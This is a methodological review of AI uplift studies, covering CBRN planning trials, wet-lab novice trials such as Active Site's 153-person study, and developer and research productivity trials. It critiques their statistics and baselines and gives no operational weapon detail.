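This design gives two estimates. The uplift in creating a plan is the average score of the model-only group minus the average day 1 score of the other two groups. The uplift in revising a plan is the crossover group's average gain from day 1 to day 2. Amazon wanted both because a model might be good at starting a plan but poor at improving one, or the reverse.

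Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime scored every plan, with extra graders when they disagreed widely. The technical experts rated accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale. Both kinds of expert estimated the probability that part or all of the plan would succeed. None of the graders knew whether the author had used the model, and staff removed remarks that would have revealed this before grading.

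Amazon found "material uplift" only in the radiological domain, where the model helped people create technically better plans, a result the paper describes as slightly above the threshold. In the chemical domain, the model improved the non-scientific parts of existing plans but not the science. It produced no material uplift in the biological or nuclear domains, and the paper rates biology the least concerning of the four.

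Experts also rated how well the model taught people. They rated the instruction as expert level or higher for 69% of the model-assisted plans in the chemical domain and 68% in the radiological domain, but only the radiological domain showed material uplift. A model can give expert-level explanations and still add little if people can reach a similar plan with a search engine.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model further and updating its content filters. When it repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

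### Does Amazon's rule miss real uplift?

Amazon counts uplift as material only if at least one measure, such as the accuracy of one part of the plan, shows gains in both creating and revising plans. Both gains must be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal at least 10% of the measure's scale. Amazon argues that these requirements give confidence that an uplift is substantial and not just noise.

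The rule makes some false alarms less likely. If a useless model had a 5% chance of passing each significance test and the tests were independent, it would pass both only 0.25% of the time. But the tests aren't independent, because they share data. If the crossover group happens to do badly on day 1, the model appears to help more with both creating and revising.

The revision test has a more serious problem, because no group revised its plan without the model. The gain on day 2 therefore includes the benefit of four more hours of work and a night to think. Even a useless model could appear to help people revise, so requiring a pass on both tests protects against false alarms much less than it seems to. Asking the control-only group to return on day 2 with a search engine would have provided the missing baseline.

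The rule can miss large effects. This table shows what Amazon would conclude from the rule if it could measure each true effect perfectly on a 100-point scale.

| True gain in creating | True gain in revising | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 11 points | Material uplift |
| 9 points | 9 points | No material uplift |
| 40 points | 5 points | No material uplift |
| 5 points | 40 points | No material uplift |

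A model that adds 40 points when people start from nothing but only a few when they revise existing work seems more dangerous than one that adds 11 points in both situations, because an attacker can choose to use the model from the beginning.

Measurement error makes it even harder to pass. If a model's true effect is exactly 10% of the scale for both creating and revising, each estimate has about a 50% chance of falling below 10%. If the errors are independent, both estimates reach 10% only about a quarter of the time, even before the significance tests are applied. A larger trial would make the estimates more precise but would not improve these odds, because the true effect is exactly at the cut-off.

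The 10% requirement is particularly strict when the measure is a probability. If the estimated chance of mass casualties rose from 1% to 9%, the danger would be nine times as great, but the rise would not count as material because it is only 8% of the scale. A rise in average accuracy from 5 to 6 on a scale of 0 to 10 would be large enough, even if both plans were certain to fail.

A better rule for a safety test would count uplift in either creating or revising plans as a warning. Amazon could halve the significance level for each test to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%. It could also set a separate cut-off for each measure, based on how much a change would matter in practice. Amazon's main conclusion about the radiological domain looks fairly safe, because the comparison for creating plans had a proper control group. "No material uplift" in the other three domains is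 a weaker finding, because a model that helped a great deal with only creating or only revising plans would get the same result.

### Cybersecurity exercises

A computer can often check whether an attempt in a cybersecurity exercise succeeded, so researchers don't need experts to guess whether a plan would work. Researchers could have people attack the same practice system, with and without a model, and compare how many get in. The four cyber capability tests in the Mythos 5.1 card instead measure what the model itself can do. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them.

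These comparisons use an older model as the baseline, so they don't show how much a person gains. They can still help estimate how often novices would succeed with the model. If a model can carry out an entire attack after one simple instruction, a novice who gives it that instruction should succeed about as often as the model does. If the model succeeds in 60% of attempts, the uplift for novices would be about 60 percentage points if none of them could succeed with ordinary tools, but only about 10 if half of them could. Estimating the uplift would therefore still require a group of people working without the model.

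### What an expert's grade measures

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls written planning trials imperfect proxies for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skills that are hard to put into words. An expert's grade of the plan itself can also be misleading.

Graders may give longer answers higher scores. In OpenAI's trial, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.82 points higher for completeness and students 0.41 points higher, but OpenAI suspected that they might simply have written down more of what they found. Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on an automated virology task, 0.77 compared with 0.81. Anthropic didn't regard this as a real loss of ability, because its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned points under the rubric. Longer answers may also explain some of the gains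 in other trials that use such rubrics.

Blind grading is meant to stop graders from favouring one arm, but model-written text is often recognisable. In the trial of 57 novices, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and more often set out as lists of steps. A grader who associates that style with competence or carelessness could score those answers differently without knowing who had a model. Researchers could reduce this problem by having someone rewrite every answer in the same format before grading.

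Experts can also disagree about whether a plan would work. In Amazon's study, technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon as intended, while specialists in terrorism and crime gave the same plans 25%. Averaging the two gives 16%, which doesn't reflect either group's view. Nobody can ethically test which estimate was closer, because that would mean carrying out the plans.

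Converting a rubric score into a chance of success is even harder. Anthropic's virology trial, for example, checked protocols for 18 possible critical failures. If each were equally likely and independent of the others, about 0.03% of protocols would have none in a group averaging 6.6 failures, compared with about 0.7% in a group averaging 4.3. Although the second group's success rate would be 27 times the first's, a trial with 10 or 12 people would probably see no successes in either group. But failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would make flawless ones more common in both groups and could make the ratio very different.

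A plan that fails on paper might still succeed in practice, because someone carrying it out would notice some of the mistakes and could ask the model how to fix them. How often this would happen depends on how well models help with unexpected problems, which a trial that ends with a written plan doesn't measure. A plan with no visible mistakes can also fail because its author can't do the work.

Despite these problems, a well-run comparison of graded plans can show whether a model helps people find and organise information. This is useful because an attacker who can't produce a coherent plan is unlikely to get much further. Anthropic's repeated trials are fairly good evidence that recent models help with this stage, although the exact ratios are uncertain.

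Researchers could use harmless procedures to test how well grades predict practical success. They could ask people to write protocols with and without a model, have experts grade the protocols, and then have the writers try to carry them out. If protocols with high grades succeeded much more often, grades would be a reasonable substitute for practical results, at least for similar work. If not, researchers could infer little about the chance of a successful attack from even a large uplift in grades.

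## What laboratory trials have found

Participants in a laboratory trial do the physical work themselves, and an instrument usually measures whether it succeeded. The few published trials use harmless procedures, so success is evidence of general laboratory skill, not of the ability to make a weapon.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each person had two chances to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a routine three-day procedure.

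| | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first row shows an apparent uplift of 40 percentage points, but in the last row the arms differ by one person. With five people per arm, an exact two-sided test reaches the 5% level only if one arm has at least four more successes than the other. The results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but they are just as consistent with no effect.

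Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, for instance by suggesting another prompt. This probably narrowed the gap, because people without the model failed more often on the first attempt and so had more to gain from help. It also means the control arm's final success rate isn't a baseline for novices working alone.

The pilot was more useful for learning how people use a model at the bench. In an earlier version with voice and video, volunteers kept getting instructions from the model to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but some people said that reading its long answers slowed them down.

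Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that significance tests make little sense for uplift studies because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. But random assignment of enough people is designed to handle that variation. They recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, which leaves more room for uplift to show. This works only if the model makes the task feasible. Otherwise, nearly everyone fails in both arms and researchers learn little, which is close to what happened in the next trial.

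### How the Active Site trial worked

The nonprofit Active Site ran the 153-novice trial mentioned earlier and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks between June and August 2025.

Participants worked alone on five tasks: using pipettes accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the "core" tasks, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

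The AI arm had 77 people, who could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For this group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, on both the devices and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let people read forums but not post on them. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment.

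In exit surveys, only four people in the internet arm reported occasional use of AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without reporting it, but contamination was probably small.

Two couriers collected the participants' samples under code names and mixed the arms before passing them on, so the assessors didn't know who had used a model. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial started and their full analysis plan before they learned who was in which arm. They lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial had ended, but they were still blinded, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour one arm.

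The treatment changed during the trial because companies released new models and everyone in the AI arm got access to them. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that took part in the study, counted four new frontier models in those eight weeks. It put the trial's cost at $1.9 million.

### Nine people finished all three core tasks

The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

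Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised its rate to 7.8% and the ratio to 1.18, so the result is no reason to think that the models made people perform worse.

Participants who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. In the internet arm, 18% assembled the DNA correctly and 12% produced the virus. If the two successes had been unrelated, about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% did. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on how many exceptionally capable novices were in each arm, and chance can easily put one or two more in one arm than the other.

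The risk difference is more informative than the ratio here. It was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. That is good evidence against the uplift of 15 or 20 points that many experts had expected. But it doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, because an increase of 6.6 points is just inside the interval.

It's also hard to say how the result applies to an attacker. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, so finishing all three was easier than completing a whole project from scratch. But an attacker could spend more than 156 hours and could study at home, which the rules forbade.

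### Cell culture and partial progress

Individual tasks had more successes than the full sequence, at least for the easier ones.

| Task | Internet arm | AI arm | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
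| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest, at 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059).

The researchers also ran a per-protocol analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. In this group, 79.7% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet arm, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

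The per-protocol result is weaker than it looks. The AI arm had 11 more successes than the internet arm in both analyses (53 against 42 in the full analysis, 51 against 40 in the per-protocol analysis). The per-protocol analysis dropped 25 people, 21 of whom hadn't succeeded, so the same lead became a larger share of those who remained. Excluding people for poor attendance can also bring back selection bias, although the arms lost similar numbers here (13 and 12).

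Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would give about 0.05 for the per-protocol result. The researchers also didn't correct for testing four tasks as secondary outcomes. The full analysis is probably the best summary of the cell-culture result, and it gives a gain of 13.6 points with an interval from −1.8 to 28.1. The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically made three attempts instead of four. Together, these results make a real benefit likely, but its size is very uncertain.

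Success rates don't capture partial progress, so the researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17). The steps are far from independent. Anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist to the end. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each step were a separate coin toss, in which case a result that lopsided would happen by luck about once in 180,000 trials.

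The result also depends on which steps are counted. Before the trial, the researchers registered one milestone for each task, and ten people in each arm reached the one for the virus task. The later list of steps set a lower bar for that task, and by that measure the AI arm did better. In a statistical model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is moderate evidence that AI helped people start and get further. That would matter for misuse if those people would eventually have finished, but an eight-week trial can't establish whether they would.

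### Pooling the five tasks

Because so few people finished, the researchers combined all the tasks in a single Bayesian model after the trial. The model includes each person's general skill and each task's difficulty, and it treats the effect of AI as varying between tasks around a common average. The estimate for a task with few successes therefore depends partly on results from the other tasks, which moves the low estimate for DNA assembly up towards the average.

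For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The upper end of this interval matches that of the main outcome's interval only by coincidence.

The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for completing the three core tasks, although the observed ratio was 0.79. Active Site quotes that interval in its public summary right after the raw success rates, so readers could easily mistake it for the trial's direct result, which is much less precise.

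Pooling assumes that the effect on one task is evidence about the effect on another. That is reasonable for general benefits, such as explaining unfamiliar terms. It is less convincing for these tasks, because participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, while the models often gave wrong answers about DNA assembly. Five tasks are also too few to show how much the effect varies between tasks. The tasks also overlap, since people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Part of the AI arm's lead on virus production may therefore be its lead on cell culture, counted again.

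The result also depends on the method. A crude average of the five risk ratios, weighted by their precision, is only about 1.1. Pipetting dominates that average, and the pipetting ratio could not have exceeded 1.3 because 78% of the internet arm succeeded. The researchers' model uses odds, which are better suited to tasks that differ so much in difficulty, but the gap between 1.1 and 1.42 is large compared with the effect they were looking for.

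A post-hoc model deserves less weight than a registered comparison because researchers choose it after seeing some of the results. They may choose an analysis, even unintentionally, partly because it gives a clearer or more interesting answer. The researchers here tried four models and report that the pooled estimates broadly agreed, which is reassuring. But all four used the same 153 people, so their agreement can't correct for a chance imbalance between the arms. The 1.42 is a sensible tentative estimate to test in the next trial.

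### What a wrong baseline cost

When the researchers planned the trial, they had to guess how many novices would succeed without AI. They based the guess on pilot simulations.

| | Internet arm, planned | Internet arm, actual | Gain from AI, planned | Gain from AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 5 points | 14 points |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18% | 27 points | −3 points |
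| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 21 points | 6 points |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 21.6 points | −1.4 points |

They were almost exactly right about cell culture but far too optimistic about the other two tasks. They also expected AI to help most with DNA assembly, the one task on which the AI arm did slightly worse.

About 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90% power if the success rates had been 18.8% and 40.4%. At the actual baseline of 6.6%, it had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, a rise to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, roughly what the planners had assumed. By the sample-size formula for comparing success rates, a trial would need about 400 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect.

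Outside experts made the same kind of mistake. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI.

Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After years of doing this work, they may have forgotten how hard it is to learn, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could be partly chance.

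After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial did at least measure the baseline, which was 6.6%. METR counts this among the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices can do in a laboratory. The next team to plan a similar trial can use this figure as its starting estimate.

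### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice and can't easily put into words. If so, better models might not help novices much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation against the participants' notebooks and chat logs. RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, carried out the analysis jointly.

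They concentrated on DNA assembly. Its first step needs no manual skill, as participants only had to work out which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI arm as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the main obstacle seemed to be the bench work.

But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted again, using what each person did in their last recorded attempt.

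| AI arm, DNA assembly | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 used an approach that could not have worked and 17 used one that could have. Among people with a workable approach, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

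The 41% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate everyone would have had with correct advice, because nobody assigned those 29 people to a workable approach at random. They may have found it because they were more careful or knew more biology, and such people are probably better at lab work too. If the other 31 had been just as capable, correct advice would have produced about 13 more successes and raised the arm's success rate from 16% to 32%. If none of the 31 could have done the manual work, correct advice would have made no difference. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how those 31 would have done with it.

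Using the last attempt probably makes the 41% too high as well. Suppose someone starts with a workable approach, fails because of a clumsy mistake, and then switches to an approach that can't work. The recount classifies this person as having chosen the wrong approach, even though the first failure came from clumsy execution. People who succeeded can't fall into that category. The sample is also small, so a 95% interval for 12 out of 29 is wide, from about 26% to 59%.

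The 41% isn't an estimate of uplift either, since it describes only people who had AI. Comparing it with the same figure for the internet arm wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because the models may affect who reaches the bench with a workable approach. If the models helped weaker participants get that far, those participants could lower the AI arm's average even if the models improved everyone's manual work.

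The recount shows that lack of manual skill wasn't the only barrier. Just over half of the people who requested materials ended up with an approach that would have failed however skilled they were. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of this to the models, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift on this task, and the forecasters' 7% for 2026 now looks low. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed, so better advice alone is unlikely to enable most novices to succeed.

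### Why high test scores didn't carry over

Models were already doing very well on written biology tests when the Active Site trial began. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices also gained a lot from models on written tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The corresponding odds ratio in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* was about 4.2. Across the five tasks of the Active Site trial, the odds ratios ranged from 0.8 to 1.8.

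Part of the gap may come from how people write the tests. The experts who write the questions have already picked out the relevant details and described them in the correct terms. But a novice with a dish of dying cells has to realise that something is wrong, guess which details are relevant and recognise a bad answer. Pictures might have helped, but 40% of the AI arm never uploaded one.

In the AI arm, people who exchanged more text with the models had somewhat higher odds of succeeding at cell culture, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73 times the odds, so the trial doesn't clearly link more use to more success. UK AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Neither finding is strong evidence that heavier use caused success, because people decided for themselves how much to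 use a model. UK AISI gives no success rate for novices without a model, so its laboratory results can't be used to estimate uplift.

Some skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants without an AI model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less convinced that it had. Both groups were guessing at an outcome they never saw, but the people who had used the models were more sceptical, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much AI would help them.

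Newer models still do worse on tests that resemble everyday laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked them what to do next. The two best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria came from the laboratory's own decisions, so an agent could lose points for a different but sensible choice.

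OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, raises a related concern that tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

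None of this measures how much current models help novices. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift trials with more advanced models as future work, so the best laboratory evidence concerns models from mid-2025. METR points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. A repeat could therefore give one arm a current model and another a model from 2025, if a developer still offers one. Comparing those two arms would show how much of any increase in uplift came from better models and how much from people getting better at using them.

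## Estimating uplift when people already work with AI

Active Site could prevent its control arm from using AI because participants were learning new skills in a laboratory that it ran. Researchers who study people doing their own jobs have less control. Many of these people now use AI every day, and some would rather skip a study than work without it.

The baseline also becomes harder to define. A programmer who has relied on an AI agent for a year may have forgotten how to do some of the work she used to do herself, so she may now be slower without it than she was before she had it. Taking the agent away for a week measures how much she depends on it, which may be more than it has added to her work.

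### Teachers who could use any AI

In spring 2025, Alp Sungu, Angela Duckworth and other University of Pennsylvania researchers ran a 10-week trial with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. According to a news report carried by KIRO 7, they gave randomly chosen teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant tailored to the national curriculum. The other teachers carried on as usual and could use any other AI tool.

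Students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Exam results didn't change on average, but they fell for students whose teachers' classes had already been getting lower marks.

The trial in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* measured the effect of offering one particular assistant to teachers who could already use others, although the title suggests a comparison with teaching without AI. Suppose every control teacher uses some other AI tool and students rate their classes out of 100.

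| Effect of control teachers' own AI | Rating with no AI | Control arm | Assistant arm | Assistant's effect compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| Lowers ratings by 3 | 70 | 67 | 65 | −5 |
| Raises ratings by 5 | 70 | 75 | 73 | +3 |

The trial would find a difference of −2 in every row. Sungu said the results might understate the risks of relying on AI-generated materials, which would be true in the second row. In the third row, the assistant is better than no AI but worse than what teachers had already found for themselves.

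Motivation fell more among students whose teachers had been heavy AI users before the trial. Similar teachers in the control arm probably kept using AI, so for this group the trial came close to comparing one AI tool with another. This hints that the drop came from this particular assistant, or from even heavier AI use, rather than from AI use in itself.

A school deciding whether to buy the assistant needs this comparison, since its teachers can already use ChatGPT. Measuring how AI as a whole has affected teaching would require a baseline that the trial didn't include.

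### Two trials of software developers

METR's first trial of software developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, is now mainly of historical interest. From February to June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

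Like a crossover trial, this design compares people with themselves. It also lets researchers study people who normally use AI, as long as they are willing to give it up for some tasks.

Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still thought it had saved them 20% of their time. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* concluded that users' opinions about their own productivity are not always accurate, but noted that newer models might give different results.

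METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

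The estimates now point to a benefit from AI, but both new intervals include zero. METR thinks developers probably do gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, though it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

The main problem was selection. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

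Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI but only two with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate for those eight tasks, but they don't represent the developer's work as a whole.

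METR argues that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers. This assumes developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because developers there were wrong even about whether AI was helping. But someone can misjudge the average gain and still pick out the few tasks with the largest gains, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias.

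Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the slowest tasks, the measured average time without AI will be too short. Some also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, which comparing times would not capture.

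METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove some of the incentive to hold back tasks, but even fewer people might agree to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power. Researchers could also choose the tasks themselves, but the result might not apply to the developers' usual work.

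### Reproducing papers with and without an agent

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a small study with fixed tasks, found a clear gain from using an AI agent. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, using the papers' code and data. Each person attempted ten papers, five alone and five with OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.4, in an order set in advance. People working alone could search the web but couldn't use AI, including AI summaries in search results.

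Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long on average as sessions with it. This is probably an underestimate, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit, while none of the 25 with it did. If each of those five would have taken six hours without the limit, the ratio would be roughly 2.4.

Nobody could hold back a task that suited the agent, so the study avoided one of METR's main problems. But the five participants also wrote the paper, and people who design a study may be more willing than most to work without AI. They also knew when they had the agent and may have expected it to help. Five people are too few to show how much the gain varies from person to person.

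The uplift study by Nadgir and colleagues also covers a kind of work that agents already do very well. It was part of a project on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing research, and the best agent solved every task on a corrected version of the benchmark. In 19 of the study's 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The person could have done something else during those sessions, so the ratio of session lengths may greatly understate the human time saved.

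The study didn't establish whether the reproductions were correct. If people working alone checked their results more carefully, part of the apparent saving could come from work the agent skipped.

### Asking people how much AI helps

When researchers can't take AI away, they can ask people how much it helps. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

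The two answers can both be right. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours on an analysis and 20 hours using AI to build an interactive dashboard. Without AI, the analysis would still have taken 20 hours but the dashboard would have taken 100, for a total of 120 hours instead of 40. By that measure, AI makes her 3 times as fast. But she would not have spent 100 hours on a dashboard. She would have spent all 40 hours on analysis. If the dashboard is worth as much as 30 hours of analysis, AI has raised the value of her work from 40 hours of analysis to the equivalent of 50, a factor of 1.25.

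The question about value is closer to the potential outcome Y(0), because it allows for the different tasks people might choose without AI. Likewise, if the developer who held back two 20-hour tasks wouldn't have done them without AI, the 36 hours he appears to save overstate what he gains.

People may also exaggerate the value. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first developer trial, which could have made them more accurate or just more sceptical. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

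AI companies use similar surveys to judge how much their models speed up research. Surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the number of respondents and the questions' wording and limited detail.

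A self-reported gain can be hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain literally to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having AI and having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking through problems. The article describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

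Records of what people produce avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge 8 times as much code per day as they did before AI. In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate what this implies for research as a whole:

researcher uplift = M<sup>β</sup>,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half, the uplift is 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as useful as before. If half of the new code adds nothing, M is 4 and the uplift falls to 2. If researchers spent only a quarter of their time coding, it is about 1.7.

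Another approach uses transcripts of people's conversations with coding agents. METR took 5,305 transcripts from its technical staff, estimated how long the tasks in them would have taken without AI, and divided that by the time people spent on them with AI. METR published the analysis in its *Notes* under a title that describes the result as an upper bound. That seems right, because people give agents many tasks that they wouldn't have done by hand.

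### Comparing Anthropic with its own past

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research by comparing the company's recent progress with its earlier trend, as in an interrupted time series. METR used this method because a company can't easily make half its researchers work without AI for a year, and it can't use a rival as a control because its rivals use AI too.

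METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it data on unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. The outcome measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI model tests into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

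METR describes the change as fitting two years of progress at the earlier rate into one year. This means that test scores are rising twice as fast, not that Anthropic releases models twice as often.

Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that some choices of method moved the estimate outside the 95% interval, which helps explain why METR's range is wider than that interval.

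The estimate depends heavily on data from unreleased models. Anthropic had previously estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. A single jump and a steeper slope look alike when there are only a few data points after the change, but they imply very different forecasts.

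#### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

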